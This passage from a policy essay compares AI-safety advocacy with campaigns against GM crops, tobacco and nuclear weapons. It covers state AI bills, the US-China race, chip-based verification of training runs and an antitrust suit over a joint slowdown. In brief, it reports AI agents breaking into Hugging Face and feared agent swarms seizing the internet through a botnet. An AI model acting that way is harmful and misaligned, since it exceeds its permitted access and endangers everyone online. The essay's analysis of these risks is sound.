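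Newspapers covered GM food more often and more critically, and opposition grew quickly. Between 1996 and 1999 it rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Activists blocked ships, tore up field trials and handed out leaflets at supermarkets, all without marches of tens of thousands of people. Destroying crops also raised the cost of research, and one British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

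Governments and shops soon gave way. In early 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains followed by the spring of 1999. That June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU tightened its rules. They had enough votes to keep any new crop from getting the majority it needed, and the European Commission chose not to override them. This de facto moratorium lasted until 2004. In 2018 European farmers still grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

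Activists had been working on the issue since the 1980s, so the whole campaign took well over a decade. The fast part, from the mad cow announcement to the moratorium, took just over three years, but even in that time AI's time horizon would double almost ten times.

The approval rule is the condition that AI safety advocates most clearly lack. Farmers could not plant a GM crop if European governments failed to agree on it, but companies can keep training new AI models while governments disagree. A licensing law would require companies to get approval first, which later campaigners could try to block, so it might be worth winning even if officials approved every model at first.

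The campaigners also had allies in office. Green parties sat in several national governments by the end of the 1990s, and each EU country could act on its own. American states have some of the same freedom, but a local AI rule would protect them less. Keeping GM seeds out of European fields also kept out the harm campaigners feared, whatever American farmers planted. A European ban on training frontier models would not protect Europeans from a catastrophe that began in California.

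### Can policy still work in time?

After METR published its estimate, some people in AI safety gave up on legislation. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue that this is premature. They admit that the prospects for a federal law within a few months "look grim", though House members have outlined two relevant bills and a growing number of legislators want to ban recursive self-improvement. They see the states as the best hope. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on the report's recommendations with the legislature in January.

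CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that by early December the state's attorney general and a state senator were introducing a bill to set AI "speed limits". Ordinary procedure could still be too slow. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass. A bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, just over three doublings after December 2026. To act sooner, legislators can add an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or use the budget. A governor can also issue an executive order or invoke emergency powers. Moses adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, so even a law passed quickly might face a long court fight.

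Such a law can still be worth pursuing if timelines are short. Hashim and colleagues quote Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory. A law that took a year would then have a two-thirds chance of passing before superintelligence arrives. They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who points out that people who give up on laws and treaties can only try to persuade the companies to slow down voluntarily, which she calls "a terrible plan".

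Legislatures can act within weeks in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a roughly $2 trillion relief package sixteen days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. By then people were dying and businesses had closed, whereas AI has not yet caused an emergency that most voters can see.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules, but this takes time, and people with short timelines think there isn't enough.

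The EU's rules on GM organisms show how long a hurried decision can last. The EU passed a stricter directive in 2001, during the moratorium. In 2018, its highest court ruled that the directive also covered crops made with newer gene-editing methods, most of which did not exist when legislators wrote it.

Expiry dates are only a partial remedy. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. Congress later made 14 of them permanent.

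A better protection is a draft that critics have already examined. California's legislators have one in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models promptly. Both chambers passed it before Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a new bill on emergency shutdowns could start from its text.

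## What changes when a government sees the industry as a national-security asset?

A well-drafted bill is of little use to campaigners if the government believes that passing it would make a rival country more powerful. Tobacco and meat companies could hardly make that argument, but in 2026 it was President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI down. Campaigners against nuclear weapons faced the same argument and sometimes won.

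### The race argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Whoever leads in AI will gain decisive economic and military power.
2. A rival is close enough to take the lead.
3. If one country slows down, the rival will carry on and overtake it.
4. A world led by the rival would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

If all four are true, anyone who campaigns for restraint at home is helping the rival, whatever they intend.

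Cigarette makers and meat producers have usually defended themselves by warning of lost jobs, farm incomes and tax revenue. These losses are limited, and a government can compensate people for them. When Congress abolished tobacco quotas in 2004, it arranged for growers to receive about $10 billion. Tobacco control also benefits a country whatever other countries do, since an American who quits smoking will probably live longer even if nobody in China quits.

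Governments can apply animal welfare rules to imports when farmers argue, as they sometimes do, that the rules will move production to places with worse conditions. California bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs wherever the farm is, and the Supreme Court let that law stand in 2023. But no import rule would protect a country from a rival's military AI, or from a catastrophe that began in the rival's data centre.

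The race argument also makes the government itself an opponent of AI safety advocates. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that once officials treat American leadership in technology as a matter of national security, they can present slowing down as the dangerous choice.

The argument's strength depends partly on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a country gains 10 points if it races alone, and its rival loses 10. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so on average neither gains. If both hold back, neither gains or loses. If there is a catastrophe, each loses a further 100 points, whoever caused it.

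| Chance of catastrophe if one races | Chance if both race | Best choice if the rival races | Best choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Race | Race |
| 15% | 20% | Race | Hold back |
| 15% | 30% | Hold back | Hold back |

With risks of 5% and 10%, both countries race and each loses 10 points on average, although both would be better off if both held back. With risks of 15% and 20%, each prefers to hold back only if it is confident the other is doing the same, so a reliable way to verify this would be valuable. With risks of 15% and 30%, racing is a mistake whatever the rival does. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about China can disagree about racing if they estimate the risks differently.

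The argument is also weaker if the leader is far ahead. A country with a one-year lead could pause for six months and still be in front, unless its rival copied or stole its work. Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot", which, if true, suggests that it could slow down somewhat and stay ahead. Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that the research institute RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because the path to superintelligence is so uncertain. The ability to verify a joint pause could be one of those options.

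### Trump, Xi and the six companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Asked about this the next day, Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that the government could add guardrails but didn't name any. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some safety measures, but said losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" on 14 September.

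Treating AI as a security matter can also lead a government to restrain AI. In June the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that the White House used export-control law because the country had no law specific to AI safety.

Later in September Trump told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" and promised to encourage the technology (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). That week the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, came to Washington for a summit. Xi said in a speech that both countries should keep AI "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The two countries agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would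 meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But on 26 September Trump ruled out putting "brakes" on AI and said of working with China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Three days later the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". He also backed a rapid expansion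 of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

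The White House wants the controls to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This responds to the break-ins of 2026, but none of the commitments with deadlines limits how capable the companies' models may be. An administration that believes in the race can accept audits because they barely reduce the country's lead. Advocates may therefore get much further by demanding audits and similar controls than by demanding a pause.

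Trump's position shifted slightly on 19 November, when he said at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". He then announced that the United States opposed regulation that would stifle it. Reports differ on which regulation he meant. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he rejected "robust" regulation, which would include American laws. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses the Turkish word for "globalist" instead of "robust", which would leave more room for domestic rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also interprets his remarks as being about global rules.

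The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). In September he had agreed to a dialogue about AI but rejected integrating the two countries' efforts, so joint guardrails would go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. But he also said American companies must keep their lead, and that same week the government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A rule about military decisions would not stop either country from training a more capable model. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

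### Would China slow down?

Chinese statements on AI risk went further than Trump's in 2026. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals that conflict with what humans expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and that it does not call for slowing down.

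China's leaders also want the benefits of AI. In Shenzhen, Xi called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged the region to use it to upgrade industry, according to IANS. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

These statements are good evidence that American officials could discuss catastrophic risk with China, but weaker evidence that China would stop. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in urging caution on the country ahead, and Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. Chinese officials might also reject a joint halt because it would leave China permanently in second place.

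### Three campaigns against nuclear weapons

Harrison concludes from his case studies that geopolitical incentives do not always override protest. His three nuclear cases are the best test of this, because governments valued nuclear weapons for much the same reason they now value AI.

Sweden worked towards a bomb from the 1940s and was able to build one by the late 1950s. Most Swedes and leading members of the governing Social Democrats were in favour. But the party's women's federation came out against the bomb in 1956, and a campaign group formed two years later. The government feared a split in the party, so it postponed the decision and meanwhile funded research into protection against nuclear attack. By the 1960s public opinion had turned against the bomb, and Sweden formally gave up the programme in 1968.

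Protest probably helped stop Sweden's pursuit of nuclear weapons by making delay the safest course for a divided party. But Sweden had other good reasons to stop. A small arsenal would have deterred little and might have drawn the country into a war, and it needed the money for the welfare state. Harrison's estimate of what protest added goes as low as one percentage point. Sweden was also never trying to lead the nuclear race, so its decision is weak evidence about how a country behaves when it believes it is winning.

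Protesters in Kazakhstan disrupted a superpower's weapons programme. The Soviet Union had been testing nuclear weapons near the city of Semipalatinsk since 1949. In February 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov went on television to read poetry, but instead told viewers about radioactive leaks from recent tests. The movement he led, named Nevada–Semipalatinsk after the American and Soviet test sites, forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The site closed in 1991, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's president, acknowledged that the protests had been key to the closure.

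The protesters had advantages that AI safety advocates lack. People near the site had lived with fallout for decades, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had recently made open protest much safer. The Soviet Union could also cancel some tests without becoming defenceless, because it had thousands of warheads.

Kazakhstan's decision to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union owed less to protest than to Moscow's continued control over their launch and US offers of money and technical help to remove them. Experts on both sides had persuaded two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to create the programme that paid for this. In 1992 President Nazarbayev suggested keeping the weapons for a time, citing fears of Russian imperialism, but Kazakhstan had given them up by 1995.

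American supporters of the nuclear freeze had to directly answer the charge that it would leave America behind in the arms race. Their best answer was that the proposed freeze applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union. President Reagan said in 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement. An FBI report made public the next year found that the Soviet Union did not control the movement.

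Neither country froze its arsenal, but Reagan's tone changed and he later became more willing to negotiate. In April 1982, as support for the freeze was growing, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Harrison gives protest more credit for this shift than for the treaties that followed. Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons, and in 1983 he was alarmed to learn that Soviet officials might have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for an attack. After 1985 he also had a partner in Gorbachev, who accepted large cuts and intrusive inspections. Reagan's supporters add that the new American missiles in Europe, which protesters had tried to stop, pressured the Soviet Union to make concessions.

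These cases show that protest can affect a strategic technology. But in these cases, protesters did not persuade a leading power to unilaterally give up a weapon it expected to be decisive. Each superpower could already destroy the other, so removing one class of missile did not put either at the other's mercy. If a small lead in AI could prove decisive, as supporters of the race believe, governments have much less room for such concessions.

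### What could inspectors check?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many civilian uses, private companies develop it, it is hard to detect, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

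In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body take control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object to a freeze on AI at today's level for the same reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better, in their view, because by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

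Arms control also depended on counting the weapons, or at least the missiles, bombers and submarines that carried them. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile launchers, which their satellites could photograph. Under their 1987 treaty, each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's territory. Inspectors can't count AI models this way, because anyone who has a model's files can copy them. Governments also can't recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

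Governments could count chips instead. Several proposals that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as a physical ingredient that governments can track, like the uranium and plutonium in a bomb. Large data centres are also hard to hide. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, and the buildings and power lines are visible in satellite images. But the images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company could also spread the chips over 100 sites using 1.4 megawatts each, though this would probably make training slower.

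Counting the chips inside a country would also miss those its companies rent abroad. The American restrictions of November 2026 covered overseas data centres because Chinese customers could use the chips there remotely.

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would need records from the chips themselves. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the training the developer had declared. If 1% of the chips had taken part in a secret run and kept a record of it, checking 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would work only if nobody could tamper with the records, and it would miss any chips the inspectors didn't know about.

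A limit on computing power would also need regular tightening, because the computing power needed to train a given model can fall much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. If better methods halved the computing power needed every eight months, a developer could train the same model with an eighth of the chips after two years.

Nuclear tests were easier to detect than AI development is. Explosions in the air released fallout that other countries could measure, and seismographs could pick up large underground blasts. A company can train and test a model without producing any comparable signal. Biological weapons are a closer match for AI in this respect, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for years afterwards.

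Governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, whereas private companies own most frontier models, though this difference may be smaller than it seems. The White House banned two Anthropic models without owning any part of the company, and officials have reportedly discussed taking government stakes in major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Owning a stake could make it easier for a government to order a halt, but it would also give it a financial reason not to.

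After Hiroshima, no government doubted what a nuclear weapon could do, but politicians still disagree about what AI could do. Trump says that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen", while others fear human extinction. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that major powers will reach a broad agreement until they share an understanding of what would keep AI development stable. A demonstration of AI's dangers that convinced those powers might therefore do more for a treaty than a better inspection method.

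Inspections could be imperfect as long as they revealed a serious violation in time to respond, which was the test American negotiators used during the Cold War. For AI, that time might be short. If a secret training run could produce a dangerous lead in four months, an inspection every six months could come too late. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest that countries could deter each other without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. But a country would still have to know that the attempt was under way.

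### Do warnings speed up the race?

Some critics think AI safety advocates helped start the race they now want to stop. Ben Landau-Taylor makes this charge in his essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). A warning that AI could overpower humanity is also a claim that AI will be extremely powerful. An investor or official may believe that claim, dismiss the danger and decide to build such an AI first.

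There is some evidence for this. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up work on human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

The atomic bomb is a more serious precedent. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret because he feared what it could lead to. In 1939 he also helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The letter helped start the American effort. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but the Americans continued after learning this and used theirs on Japan.

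Advocates can reply that governments no longer need anyone to tell them AI is powerful, because by 2026 they could see what the products did and how much companies were investing. Trump wants to win the race while calling the danger a hoax, so fear of a takeover clearly doesn't motivate him. This doesn't fully answer the charge, because he has accepted the power and dismissed the danger, just as the critics feared. But he might well have done so even if nobody had warned of extinction.

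Advocates also can't build support for a treaty without explaining what it is meant to prevent. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study is also in Hatz's review, found that for a few years after 1944, the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to seriously consider proposals for international control that would normally have seemed extreme. Those proposals failed, but advocates who kept quiet about the danger would have little hope of getting a treaty even considered.

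Advocates are more likely to speed up the race if they warn that China could use superintelligence to dominate the world, because that gives American officials a reason to build it first. Warning that nobody knows how to control superintelligence instead gives officials a reason to doubt that winning would be worth anything. Amodei used both arguments in September, calling for a slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, as ABC News reports.

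The charge that warnings about AI encourage the race to build it is most convincing for the years before ChatGPT, when few investors took human-level AI seriously and a small group of worried people could influence who started a company. It is a much weaker reason for advocates to keep quiet now. Another warning does little to encourage a government that is already racing, and voters who never hear the warnings have no reason to ask it to stop.

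## What changes when the industry itself warns of the danger?

Tobacco campaigners made some of their biggest gains by proving that cigarette companies had privately known about the danger they publicly denied. That tactic works only when companies hide what they know. The heads of several leading AI companies already say publicly that AI could escape human control, and in 2026 some of them asked for its development to slow down. Advocates can quote these statements, but they can't cause a scandal by revealing what executives have already said.

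### What the cigarette companies hid

In December 1953, soon after a study found that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met in New York and agreed to hire a public relations firm. The next month they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research.

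Some of their own employees thought otherwise. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical studies in 1953 and concluded that they tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". A 1969 memo from the same company summed up its strategy as "Doubt is our product."

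For decades, smokers' lawsuits against tobacco companies failed. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the widower of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who had died of lung cancer, but a higher court overturned the award and the family's lawyers eventually gave up.

The tobacco industry's secrets began to come out in 1994. That April the heads of seven companies swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks newspapers were reporting on thousands of pages that a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had secretly copied from Brown & Williamson's files. Mississippi sued the industry in May and Minnesota in August. Minnesota's lawyers sought the industry's internal documents as a central aim of their case and obtained about 35 million pages. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others, admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer,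 and agreed to hand over its own records.

Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately with the tobacco companies for about $40 billion in total. In November 1998 the other 46 states reached the main settlement, which they expected to cost the companies $206 billion over 25 years. It also required the companies to close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, and to put their documents online. In 2006 a federal judge drew on those documents when she ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

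The tobacco companies' internal documents weakened their usual defence, that smokers had chosen the risk. A jury that had read "Doubt is our product" might well blame the company instead and award heavy punitive damages. With dozens of states suing at once, settling was safer for the companies than going to trial, and public anger made it harder for politicians to protect them. But the documents would not have been enough without the medical bills the states had paid.

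Campaigners have also tried to use oil companies' internal records against them. In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, told its executives that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. The company later spent years stressing the uncertainty in public, and journalists published the internal records in 2015. New York State then sued Exxon for misleading investors about the cost of future climate rules. The records were embarrassing but did not prove that offence, and the state lost in 2019.

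### Companies that ask to go slower

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which it said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It would not stop alone because it thought this would only put another company in front, and it warned that a lone slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on (Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*). Transformer notes that the company confidentially filed to go public that same week.

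On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website soon listed 1,171. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They went to the government because, they said, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

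Amodei went further on 12 September. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

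1. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Sam Altman also agreed and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

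None of this goes as far as PauseAI wants. Altman said pacing meant making progress "slower than it otherwise could be", not stopping it. Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. In a second essay, on 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". When advocates quote the executives' warnings, opponents are therefore likely to cite these objections to a pause.

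### Would slowing down together be illegal?

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They say the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers and collect three times their losses. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they treat the employees' July statement as an early sign of the agreement (Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

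The complaint against the AI companies contains no leaked documents, because the plaintiffs say the companies made their deal openly. In their words, it was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Minnesota had used antitrust law against the cigarette companies for nearly the opposite reason, accusing them of agreeing to hold back research into smoking's harms and safer cigarettes.

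A joint pause would carry legal risk whatever the outcome of this lawsuit. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn deals between competitors to limit output without considering any justification. Felstead thinks a formal joint pause might fall into this category. The features that would let companies trust a pause, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Safety might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that price competition among engineers would endanger the public.

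Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew the risk and that OpenAI's reply shows they went ahead anyway.

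The Trump administration called the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

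Antitrust specialists object less to cooperation between AI companies than to exempting it from antitrust law. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them about an exemption, most opposed it but saw value in regulators telling companies in advance whether they would object to a particular plan. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Miller also thinks existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate than the debate over an exemption implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

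Advocates can avoid most of this dispute by demanding a law. Felstead points out that if Congress ordered every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a danger threshold, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Nobody would have to trust them with an exemption.

### Three explanations for the warnings

One explanation is that the executives mean what they say. They may fear the technology but build it anyway because they expect a less careful rival to do so if they stop. Another is that the warnings are marketing, since a product that could take over the world must be very powerful, and investors want powerful products. Critics also suspect the companies want rules that only large, established developers can afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would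 draw the last two accusations.

These explanations can all be true of the same person. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by making its rivals adopt tests it already runs. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. The timing of Anthropic's June essay looks like marketing, but a sincere company with a share sale coming might have published it then too. A warning in a share prospectus shows little about motives, because companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Better evidence would come from situations where the explanations predict different behaviour.

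| Evidence to look for | Sincere fear | Marketing | Shutting out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding limit that would cost the leading companies most | They support it | They oppose it | They oppose it |
| A safety law that exempts small developers | They support it | They may support it if it costs little | They want the exemption removed |
| Private messages about the danger | Staff are as worried as in public | Staff discuss the warnings as publicity | Staff discuss which rivals the rules would hurt |

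On the first test, Anthropic has done a little. On 30 November it promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it might lengthen that period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has promised.

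Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much these steps would delay AI progress. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation by about two months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

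Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Investors didn't seem to mind the offer, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*), though shares move for many reasons. Still, a sincere company might also offer only small steps if it believed it would lose its lead by stopping alone. The better test of sincerity is whether the company would make a large sacrifice if its rivals had to make it too.

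Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including ones that a company uses only internally, but OpenAI disagrees. In its June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI accepted mandatory evaluations but said the evaluating agency should not be able to "approve or block deployments", Transformer reports. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, a year after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system. Its president, Greg Brockman, has given money to Leading the Future, the pro-industry political network. Asked about those donations, Altman spoke of the need to "fight back" against competitors. A voter who hears Altman call for pacing has good reason to look at what OpenAI and its leaders support in practice.

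The evidence on Anthropic is more favourable but still mixed. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before he had a company to promote. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on large companies. A business seeking protection from regulation and liability would want a weak federal law that overrode state laws and limited lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

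Private messages would be the most revealing evidence. Plaintiffs may obtain some if the subscribers' suit or the states' cases against OpenAI go far enough for them to demand internal records, as Minnesota's lawyers did.

Most voters already believe the AI industry's warnings. In a poll reported in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 60% of voters and 65% of swing voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Tobacco campaigners spent decades persuading people that the industry's reassurances were false, whereas AI safety advocates can cite the industry's own statements. But believing executives' warnings doesn't mean trusting them to write the rules, and most Americans want independent standards for AI companies.

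The warnings have also given politicians an excuse to do nothing. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, told the executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and slow down on their own. Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop rather than come to the government for regulation. This is a fair challenge to the companies, but as a policy it makes everyone else's safety depend on their goodwill, and it fails if even one company refuses.

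### What is left to expose

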